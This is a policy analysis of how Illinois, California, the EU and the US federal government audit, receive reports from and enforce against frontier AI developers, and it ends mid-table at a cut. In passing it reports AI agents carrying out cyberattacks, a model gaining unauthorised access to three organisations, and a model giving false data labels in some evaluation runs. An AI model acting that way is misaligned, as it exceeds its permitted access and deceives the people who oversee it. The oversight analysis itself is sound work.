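The developer chooses and pays the auditor. To protect the auditor's independence, the law bars them from having any financial interest in the developer, presumably other than the fee. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also mentions detailed rules on competence and screening for conflicts of interest. The auditor must receive all the necessary materials and follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules, according to DLA Piper (2026).

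Within 30 days, a summary and a redacted version of the audit report must be public, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general must receive the results, according to a summary of the law by the technology supplier Carahsoft. Under New York City's hiring law, some employers paid for an audit and then kept it private. These requirements prevent AI developers from doing the same, but a developer that dislikes its result can still look for a more lenient auditor the following year.

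In Illinois, a bad audit finding leads to a fine only if the attorney general sues and wins, because nobody else can enforce the act. California and New York also penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, and a company will probably publish one framework for all three states. The Illinois finding could therefore give the attorneys general of California and New York evidence from an audit they had no power to commission.

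Illinois may eventually let developers comply with federal requirements in place of some of its own. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the state must identify federal requirements, including those on audits, that are at least as strict as its own. No such federal audit exists yet. DLA Piper describes a draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, that would have the federal government license auditing organisations. It also describes a Virginia law that orders officials to study the idea.

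### What California has enacted

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate auditors but add no new requirement to be audited.

The first, SB 813, lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for choosing them and procedures for suspending them for reasons such as conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows these organisations to accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but the fees can't depend on the result. Under the law, no developer has to engage one. The bill's author also calls the framework voluntary in a press release from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

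A developer might hire a designated auditor anyway, because the audit could help it in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence. This rewards careful companies but also gives careless ones a reason to look for a lenient auditor.

Each designated organisation must report every year on its methods and on any changes to its funding or governance that affect its independence. It doesn't have to report what it found at any company, so legislators won't necessarily learn from these reports whether the models it examined were safe.

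The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must sign and date their reports, avoid relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and not retaliate against employees who are whistleblowers. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry or refer the case to the attorney general.

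Legislators weakened one of these rules before the bill passed. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to join a leading AI lab could write a favorable report and apply for a job there as soon as their work on the audit ends.

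### What California may do next

Nine days after signing those laws, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend further changes by 16 November. The order followed the cyberattacks by AI agents that summer. According to CalMatters, he asked how the law could require outside safety evaluators at AI companies, independent verification of the companies' frameworks and a "kill switch" for dangerous models. Two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill with some of the same ideas. The order also directed agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405, but it imposed no new duties on AI companies.

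The agencies responded with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a set of proposals that the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced on 18 November. The state would set baseline safety standards instead of leaving each company to write its own, and independent organisations would test models throughout training, development and deployment. These changes would remove the main limit of the Illinois audit, which largely checks whether a company has kept its own promises.

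The auditors would need a state licence, which officials could revoke if an auditor lacked independence or expertise. Auditors would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency. Other proposals would protect contractors and former employees who report problems, and make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

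The most drastic proposal would let officials order a developer to stop running a model. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger passed. This would be a far stronger sanction than a $1 million fine, but it is meant for emergencies, so it wouldn't punish a company for a late or misleading report about a model that seemed safe.

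Legislators can start introducing bills to enact these ideas on 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, and Anthropic welcomed the discussion of independent evaluation. But legislators cut mandatory audits from SB 53 only a year earlier, so parts of the plan may not survive.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

In Illinois, developers choose and pay their auditors, and SB 813 allows the same. An auditor who withholds approval too often may lose the client. Access adds to the pressure, because AI testers have usually worked with whatever a company agreed to show them. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) reports that METR had only "limited access" for an evaluation in 2024. In October 2026, METR staff member Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing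 that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them, CalMatters reported.

The best test of this arrangement is a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Under the existing rules, each plant hired and paid a private auditor to measure its pollution and report to the regulator. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system in which the auditor was chosen at random, a central fund paid a fixed fee, and independent engineers repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

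Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, when 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution, probably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell whether random assignment, central payment or the repeat measurements mattered most. We also shouldn't expect AI auditors to mislead regulators as often as the Gujarat auditors did. AI auditors work for a few famous companies under much closer public attention, and some are nonprofits whose reputations depend on candour. But the results are a serious warning about SB 813's main safeguard, the ban on fees that depend on the audit's outcome. A plant in Gujarat could influence its auditor without such a fee, because it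 could hire someone else next time.

An invented example shows how strong an auditor's incentive to approve bad practices can be. An auditor has five clients who each pay it $2 million a year. If it criticises one of them and loses the contract, it loses $2 million a year. If it wrongly approves that client's practices and the state finds out, it loses its licence and all $10 million. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the expected loss from a false approval is $1 million, half of what the auditor would lose by being honest. Unless the auditor also cared about its reputation or its conscience, the state would have to catch more than one in five false approvals to make honesty the better choice.

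### Remedies and the supply of auditors

California's advisers suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting developers choose them. An auditor could then criticize a developer without being dismissed for it. Developers would have fair reasons to reject some auditors, such as those with poor security or close ties to a competitor, because an auditor sees trade secrets and perhaps the details of how to misuse a model. The state could let a developer reject a limited number of auditors, with written reasons, so that it couldn't keep rejecting them until it got the one it wanted.

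Assignment also would not remove every temptation, because auditors might still hope for consulting work or a job at the company. AB 1405 restricts job offers only during the audit.

Repeat checks would be harder for AI than for factory smoke, which an engineer can measure again. Two honest evaluators can reach different conclusions about the same model, as METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed, so it would be unfair to punish an auditor merely because a second one disagreed. The state could more easily recheck facts, such as whether a test took place before a model's release or whether the auditor read the records it claimed to.

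Rotation limits how long an auditor and a client have to become too close. US law already requires the lead partner on a listed company's financial audit to step aside after five years, although the same firm can keep the client. Under a similar rule for AI, each auditor would know that a successor would eventually scrutinise its work. But a new auditor needs time to learn how a company's systems work, and rotation helps little if only two or three organisations are qualified to take over.

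Qualified auditors seem to be scarce. When OpenAI released Astra, it named eight outside groups that had tested the model or its safeguards, and some of them covered only one subject, such as biology or hacking. A full audit of a framework needs people who understand model evaluation, computer security, biological weapons and corporate governance, and AI companies want to hire many of the same people. Illinois's audits begin the day California's criteria for designated auditors are due, and a year before the California registry has to open. Some auditors may therefore start work before California, the state most active in regulating them, has decided what qualifies them, unless Newsom's order speeds up the process.

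Accounting firms could fill part of the gap. AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from some of its requirements under certain conditions, which suggests that legislators expect them to take part. Accountants routinely check whether a company followed its own procedures, which is a large part of the Illinois audit. They would probably need outside specialists to judge whether a weapons test was sound. California's advisers also propose a surcharge on auditors' fees to pay for a public computing cluster. That would make audits more expensive, and developers that can negotiate an audit's scope might respond by buying shorter ones.

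Auditors would have a strong reason to look closely if they were liable for part of the damage when a model they had negligently approved caused harm. But a catastrophe of the kind these laws describe could cost more than $1 billion, which no small nonprofit could pay and few insurers would want to cover. Unlimited liability might drive away the auditors with the most relevant skills and leave the work to large firms. A fine proportional to the auditor's fees, together with the loss of its licence, would be less likely to do so.

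Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for long periods, would help most by noticing changes sooner. Someone who is present while engineers retrain a system can notice a change in January that a yearly auditor might first read about in December. In his order, Newsom asked how to require outside evaluators at AI companies, and the nuclear regulator's on-site inspectors are an existing model. But an embedded evaluator also spends time with the engineers, depends on their cooperation and may come to see problems as they do. If the company also pays the evaluator's salary, it has even more influence than it would over a visiting auditor. Embedding would therefore work best if the state assigned evaluators and rotated them regularly, which would require still more qualified people.

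## The European Union's model reports and the powers behind them

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can appoint its own experts to test a general-purpose AI model and can demand the model's weights and source code for them to examine. It gained these powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the companies' duties began. In Illinois, by contrast, a developer will choose and pay the auditor who checks its compliance. The Commission's AI Office supervises the companies day to day and receives their Model Reports. These contain much more than the summaries California gets, but the public sees at most a shortened version.

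### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places some duties on developers of all general-purpose models and further duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the potential of the most capable models to cause large-scale harm. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the law presumes systemic risk if a developer used more than 10^25 operations to train the model. That threshold is a tenth of California's, so the EU's rules probably cover more models, though the Commission is reviewing the EU threshold.

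The *Article 53* page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act lists every provider's duties. A provider must write technical documentation that includes its test results, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

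According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

Neither article requires a company to send officials a safety report before it releases a model. The company can keep the technical documentation on file until the AI Office asks for it. The Model Report comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the Code promise to follow it as a way of showing that they comply with the Act.

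### What a Model Report contains

The Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), sets out the contents in detail.

| Part | What the company must provide |
|---|---|
| The model | Its capabilities, training and expected uses, including any use in building or testing other models; the principles it should follow; its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user's |
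| The decision to proceed | A detailed argument that the risks are acceptable; the conditions under which that argument would fail; an account of how the company decided |
| Evidence | All evaluation results relevant to the risks, with the scoring methods and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation |
| Safeguards | Protections against misuse and theft, and the known limits of the protections against misuse |
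| Outside checks | Any available reports by independent evaluators, or a justification for using none |
| Future changes | Plans for developing the model over the next six months, and any discoveries that change the wider risks |

The most unusual item is the list of conditions under which the company's own argument would fail. A company might argue, for example, that its model is safe to release because it can't carry out a cyberattack without human help. It would have to name the evidence that would undermine this argument, such as an outside tester getting the model to carry out an attack unaided. If that happened, the company would have to update its report, and if it didn't, officials could quote the report against it.

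As in California, companies set their own danger thresholds. But the Code requires the main thresholds to be measurable and based on what a model can do, so a promise of "appropriate measures" would not be enough. At least one threshold must be above the current model's level. A company can still set a threshold too high, and officials would have to know the science well to challenge it.

The random samples should help officials catch misleading scores. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on OpenAI's 60-question test of biological weapons knowledge imply that it refused about 16 questions. An official who received five random answers would have had about an 80% chance of seeing at least one refusal, and could have asked how OpenAI scored refusals.

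Five samples are much less likely to reveal rare behaviour. Apollo Research found that Astra gave false data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, so five random runs would have had less than a 1% chance of including one. The Code therefore also requires the company to provide any individual runs that materially help explain a risk, and the AI Office can ask for a larger sample. But the company picks the samples and decides which runs matter, so officials still rely on its honesty.

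### When a report is due and when it expires

A signatory must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time it puts the model on the EU market. It can redact only what national security law requires it to. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay. For a model released on Thursday 3 September 2026, the full report could arrive as late as 24 September.

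The Code would tolerate a delay similar to the one in 2025, when Google took about three weeks to publish a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the meantime, officials would have the company's argument for releasing the model and its account of wider changes in risk, but not necessarily the test results. Allowing this delay is sensible if a team is still writing up its tests, but riskier if officials most need to see those tests, because the public can already use the model.

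The Code also requires a company to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its argument for release. Examples include further training, access to new tools, a serious incident or near miss, and better testing methods that cast doubt on the earlier results. Before releasing a model it has deliberately changed, the company must finish a new assessment and update the report. It then has five business days to send a confirmed update to the AI Office.

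A company must also update its reports for its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model meets the Code's test for being as safe as an earlier one.

A fixed interval helps because officials can see when it has passed, although a company could claim that an exception applied. The Code is weaker on models that stay inside the company, such as the constantly adjusted system in Kwon and Casper's example. The rule about updating before release wouldn't apply to them, and the Code sets no date for a first Model Report on a model that never reaches the market. California's quarterly summary, though thin, has an advantage here.

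### Incident deadlines

The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. It runs from the day the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved.

| Result of the incident | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the escape of model weights | 5 days |
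| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must explain the root cause, including the inputs the model received and how any safeguards failed. California doesn't require any such follow-up.

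Under the Code, a serious cyberattack is reportable even if nobody is hurt. The July attack on Hugging Face, which apparently fell outside California's duty, seems to fit the second row of the table. *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier Euractiv report that OpenAI had notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act.

As in California, a company that doesn't notice an incident has no deadline to meet. The Code reduces this problem by requiring signatories to look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, social media posts and research papers. These sources would help least with an accident that happened entirely inside the company.

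### Who signed, and what the others must show

On 1 August 2025 the Commission announced 26 early signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Mistral, according to Kroet (2025). Anthropic signed too. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which commits it to Model Reports but not to the Code's rules on transparency and copyright. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was on the first list.

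Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, as Euronews (2025) reported. He was partly right, since the Code adds details that the Act doesn't require, such as five random samples and an update every six months. But the Act's duties are so broad that someone has to decide what satisfies them, and a company that doesn't follow the Code must make its own case that it complies.

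Article 53 requires a company that neither adheres to an approved code nor follows a harmonised European standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Meta, for instance, could submit its own risk assessments and explain how they meet each duty, without following the Code's outline or schedule. Officials would therefore find it harder to call a non-signatory's report late or incomplete, and would have to judge whether the company's whole approach was adequate.

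Signatories get simpler supervision in return. The European Commission has promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code. CSET goes further, describing a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code complies with the Act. That seems too strong, because Article 53 gives this presumption to companies that follow harmonised standards, and under the Code's own text, reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

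A breach of the Code is not automatically a breach of the law, as a breach of a published framework is in California. The Commission would have to connect a missing Model Report to a breach of the Act. This shouldn't be difficult if the company has no other evidence that it assessed the risks, but it could be difficult if the company did careful work and sent the report two months late.

The Code's signatories have formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to encourage consistent application of the Code, according to the European Commission. Companies and officials can use it to settle ambiguous wording before it leads to a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex.

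### From a request to a fine

The Commission has four main powers over providers of general-purpose models.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Request documents and other information | It needs them to assess compliance |
| Article 92 | Evaluate the model, using its own staff or independent experts | The information it received is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
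| Article 93 | Request safeguards, or ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate; a request for new safeguards must follow an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| Article 101 | Fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company acted intentionally or negligently |

The Commission doesn't have to use all of these powers or follow their order. It could fine a company for ignoring an information request without testing its model. If the scientific panel that advises the AI Office raised an alert about a dangerous model, officials could start with an evaluation. The Commission can also fine a company that doesn't comply with a "request" under Article 93. A company can try to end a case earlier by offering to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make that promise binding.

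The biggest difference from the American state laws is the Commission's power to test a model. Under the *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, the Commission can ask for the same access the company's employees have, which can include the model's weights and the computers that run it. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging of what the evaluators do, so that the company can't study the official tests and train its next model to pass them.

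The Commission chooses the experts. Companies can object to an expert in writing but have no veto. An evaluator therefore has much less reason to please the company than one of the private auditors in Gujarat did. But many of the few people qualified to test frontier models have recently worked with the companies that build them. The rules don't automatically exclude these people, but the Commission must consider their contracts with the company under investigation, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months.

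The Commission can stop a release before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence that the company has broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage. Before imposing an ordinary fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It generally has five years from the end of the violation to impose a fine, although a new information request restarts the period, up to a limit of about ten years. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

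If a company left a worrying test result out of its Model Report, the Commission would probably have to prove that the omission broke the Act itself before it could impose a fine. The clearest ground for a fine under Article 101 is a misleading answer to a formal information request, and a Model Report sent under the Code isn't an answer to such a request. The Commission could avoid this problem by formally requesting every result from, say, tests of a model's knowledge of biological weapons. If the company left the result out again, the Commission could fine it for an incomplete answer. Routinely following up Model Reports with short formal requests would give companies a stronger reason to be candid, but officials would still need a way to find out what was missing, such as a whistleblower or their own tests.

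### The first four months

Before August 2026, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported in May that officials had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting access, although Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested it. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a different model without being asked.

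The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August, but *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) dates them to 29 August. In one set, the AI Office asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models in use. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

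Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, reports that the document was titled "Simple request for information". A company could take that title to mean that answering is optional. According to Mondaq, companies don't have to answer "simple" requests about certain AI systems, which are covered by different rules. But Article 91 requires a model's provider to supply what the Commission requests, and Article 101 allows a fine if the provider doesn't.

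The summer's cyberattacks prompted at least some of the questions. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Euronews reported in October that the AI Office had written to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and to Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Officials had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. The letters were probably part of the August requests, since they covered the same subjects.

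Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, probably because it mainly regulates companies that place models on the EU market, and the Hugging Face attackers ran on experimental models. The Commission has declined to discuss which versions were involved or whether they were available in the EU, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If a court disagreed, the EU could lose much of its authority over accidents that happen before release, when a warning is most useful.

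In October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Arab48 says the replies were about safety and security, but Mondaq gives that number for the copyright requests. Mondaq's account is more specific about which companies received which requests, so 30 companies may not have answered detailed questions about catastrophic risk.

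Public accounts of the AI Office's work up to early December describe requests and preparations, but no compulsory evaluations or fines. Four months is too short to call this weak enforcement, because officials had to wait for replies to their requests and the incidents raise new legal questions.

The AI Office may also lack staff. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 people, but many of them work on research funding, innovation and other policy, which leaves far fewer to read Model Reports. The office can also draw on its scientific panel of 60 experts, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The Commission is building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself. Until these are ready, it will find it hard to use its power to demand a model's weights, because it would need somewhere safe to store them.

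### The Commission's record with online platforms

The Commission already runs a similar system for the largest social networks, search engines and online shops. The EU's Digital Services Act requires each to assess every year the risks its service creates, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. Each must also pay for a yearly independent audit. The platform chooses the auditor, but the auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't sell the platform other services in the year before or after the audit.

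Platforms must publish their risk assessments and audit reports within three months of receiving the audit, so anyone can see whether a platform has done so. They can remove confidential material from the public version, but must send the Commission the complete text and their reasons for each removal.

This process is slow. The first platforms owed their assessments at the end of August 2023, the first audits followed about a year later, and most of the reports became public in late November 2024, about 15 months after the assessments were due. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and a more capable model within two months. With a 15-month wait, a safety report on GPT-5.6 would appear in October 2027. AI companies need to publish their reports much sooner, even if the audit has to follow later.

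Enforcement has been slow too. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X (formerly Twitter) in December 2023 and sent it preliminary findings in July 2024. In December 2025, almost two years after opening the case, it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. It kept open the part of its investigation that concerned illegal content and disinformation. X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026. If the Commission opened a case against an AI developer in January 2027 and took equally long, it would issue the fine around the end of 2028.

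The Commission fined X for a misleading verification badge, an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and obstacles for researchers who wanted public data. Outsiders could observe all three. It is much harder to prove whether a platform has honestly assessed its own risks, and we can't tell from the X fine whether the Commission can do it. Most disputes about Model Reports would be of this harder kind.

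The Commission's record gives AI companies some reason to take the threat of a fine seriously. It penalised X despite strong objections from the US government. It also fined Google €890 million in July 2026 under another digital law, the Digital Markets Act, as etailment reports. But a developer that expects a fine only after several years may still prefer to release its model now and argue later. The power to keep a model off the market should deter such a company more than a fine would.

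### Confidential reports and public ones

Because Model Reports are confidential, officials can see details that would be dangerous to publish, such as how Astra broke into a browser. But only officials can notice a missing or weak report. The Code requires companies to publish a summary of a Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. If a company publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it judged a summary unnecessary, took the 15-day extension or never wrote a report. A published summary can leave out sensitive commercial information, and outsiders can't compare it with the full report.

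The requests of August 2026 show why this matters. The Act requires a public summary of a model's training content, so anyone could check which companies had not published one. The AI Office found more than 30 such companies within weeks of gaining its powers, and a copyright holder could have compiled much of the same list. Nobody outside the Commission could compile such a list for Model Reports.

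The public transparency reports that California requires partly fill the gap. Europeans can read them, and the AI Office can compare them with the confidential Model Reports. If the public report gave one score for a test and the confidential report gave three, officials would have a good reason to ask why. This works less well for models between the two laws' computing thresholds, because their developers must file a report in Europe but not in California.

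The AI Office could also publish a list of the models it has received reports on, with the date of each report's latest version and whether that version is interim. This would reveal no trade secrets. Release dates are usually public, so journalists could identify late reports, much as the Bennett Institute's tracker does for clinical trials.

Outsiders need to be able to test the models and publish what they find, because a list of dates wouldn't expose a weak report. The Code protects independent evaluators who do this within certain rules. A signatory can't normally block their findings for more than 30 business days, though it can ask for longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. Evaluators whose findings contradict a company's public summary can therefore usually publish them within about six weeks, and the AI Office can check them against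 the full Model Report.

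## The US federal reporting duty and its repeal

A US federal reporting duty for frontier developers lasted less than 15 months. It rested on a presidential order, which the next president cancelled on his first day in office, whereas only EU legislators can repeal the AI Act. The federal government now relies on voluntary promises, so state laws matter more, but Congress could override them and courts could find that parts of them violate the right to free speech.

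### What the 2023 order required

President Joe Biden created the duty on 30 October 2023 in *Executive Order 14110*. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term meant a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public health, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Until the department set its own threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure California later used. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23.

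Companies had to report their current and planned training, who held the model's weights, and how they protected the training and the weights from attack. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what they had done to make the model safer. Anyone who owned a very large computer cluster had to report its location and computing power.

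Congress had passed no law requiring these reports, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries that national defence depends on. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, criticised this use of a Cold War law. The Act also lets the president inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony, powers that California's emergency office lacks. The government could therefore, in principle, have checked what companies reported.

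### The quarterly rule that Commerce proposed

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, first collected the information through a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024).

A company would email BIS each quarter if it had trained a model above the threshold or acquired a large enough cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. For example, a company planning a training run in July would notify BIS by 15 April. If BIS sent its questions on 1 May, the answers would be due on 31 May, before training began. California's transparency report, by contrast, is due only when a developer deploys the model.

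BIS would return an incomplete answer and allow 14 days to correct it. A company that had reported a training run or cluster would have to confirm every quarter that it had nothing new to report, until it had done so seven times in a row. The State Department refused to require this kind of confirmation from other agencies, and NHTSA stopped requiring it from carmakers.

BIS estimated that the survey would take companies a combined 5,000 hours a year. It expected the survey to cover at most 15 companies, so each would spend about 330 hours, a small burden for a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

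The proposal, however, didn't require companies to report accidents when they happened, and it set no penalty of its own for late answers. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, by the AI policy research group IAPS, recommended a voluntary channel for company staff and third parties to send in information.

### What is known about the reports

*Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), a Commerce Department announcement, says that developers had told the department about their red-team results, training plans and large clusters. It doesn't give the number of reports, name the companies or mention any check on the reports' contents.

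Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said in January 2024 that the government wanted the safety data "so we can review it". According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and other tech giants will have to warn the US government*, she did not say what the government might do with the information. The Defense Production Act generally forbids publishing such information, so outsiders can't tell whether officials examined the reports closely or whether any report was late or incomplete.

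Even the number of companies above the thresholds is uncertain. In September 2024, more than seven months after its survey, BIS put the number at "between zero and 15". It may have chosen such a wide range to protect confidential answers, or it may not have known the exact number.

### Repeal and the voluntary accord

President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. BIS had not yet finalized its quarterly rule. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) shows that the department's spring 2025 agenda still listed the rule at the "final rule stage", but that may have been an old entry nobody had removed. A later president could probably revive the duty without Congress as long as the Defense Production Act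 remains in force, and a successor could cancel it again.

Trump's own policy has relied on voluntary cooperation. In June 2026 he ordered a scheme that lets the government examine frontier models before release if the developers agree. On 29 September he and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document he described as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026).

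Each company promised to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check it too, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the process. The internal team and the outside evaluator report to that committee, according to Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

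These reports stay inside the company because the accord doesn't require anyone to send them to the government or the public. The accord isn't a law, so the government can't fine a company for breaking it. As Kumari points out in *US AI accord*, it also doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Two companies could commission very different audits and both keep their promise.

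The accord could still improve safety if boards take bad findings seriously. Its signatories accept that legislators may later turn its measures into law. Trump has also created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027, but creating it did not require companies to report anything.

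### Federal override

A valid federal law can displace, or pre-empt, state laws on the same subject. A president can't do this alone, but Trump has tried to discourage states from regulating AI. An order he signed on 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. It also directed officials to identify state laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment's free-speech guarantee (White House, 2025).

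In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as pre-empted by federal regulation. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the commission has this power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Courts have not settled the question. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, but Colorado replaced it with a weaker one before any court ruled.

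Political pressure has stopped, or helped to stop, at least one bill. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that a frontier AI bill was "unfixable". The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It had passed a House committee without opposition but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

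Congress has the power to override state laws but has not agreed on how to use it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a shorter ban drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat.

In July 2026 the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the state laws on frontier models. The ban would probably block much of what California's agencies proposed in November, including independent testing and a 48-hour deadline for incident reports.

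On 19 November Trahan outlined a different approach, called floor pre-emption, in which federal law would override only weaker state laws. For example, a federal deadline of five days for incident reports would replace California's 15 days but not New York's 72 hours. Comparisons would be harder when a state law was stricter in one respect and looser in another, for example if it required fewer audits but required more of each to be published.

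*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who has not endorsed the changes. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January, which makes a broad ban on state laws less likely. But Trump can still veto a bill he considers too strict.

### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. How strictly a court reviews a disclosure law depends on what the law makes a company say. Lawfare describes three standards:

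| Standard | When it applies | What the state must show |
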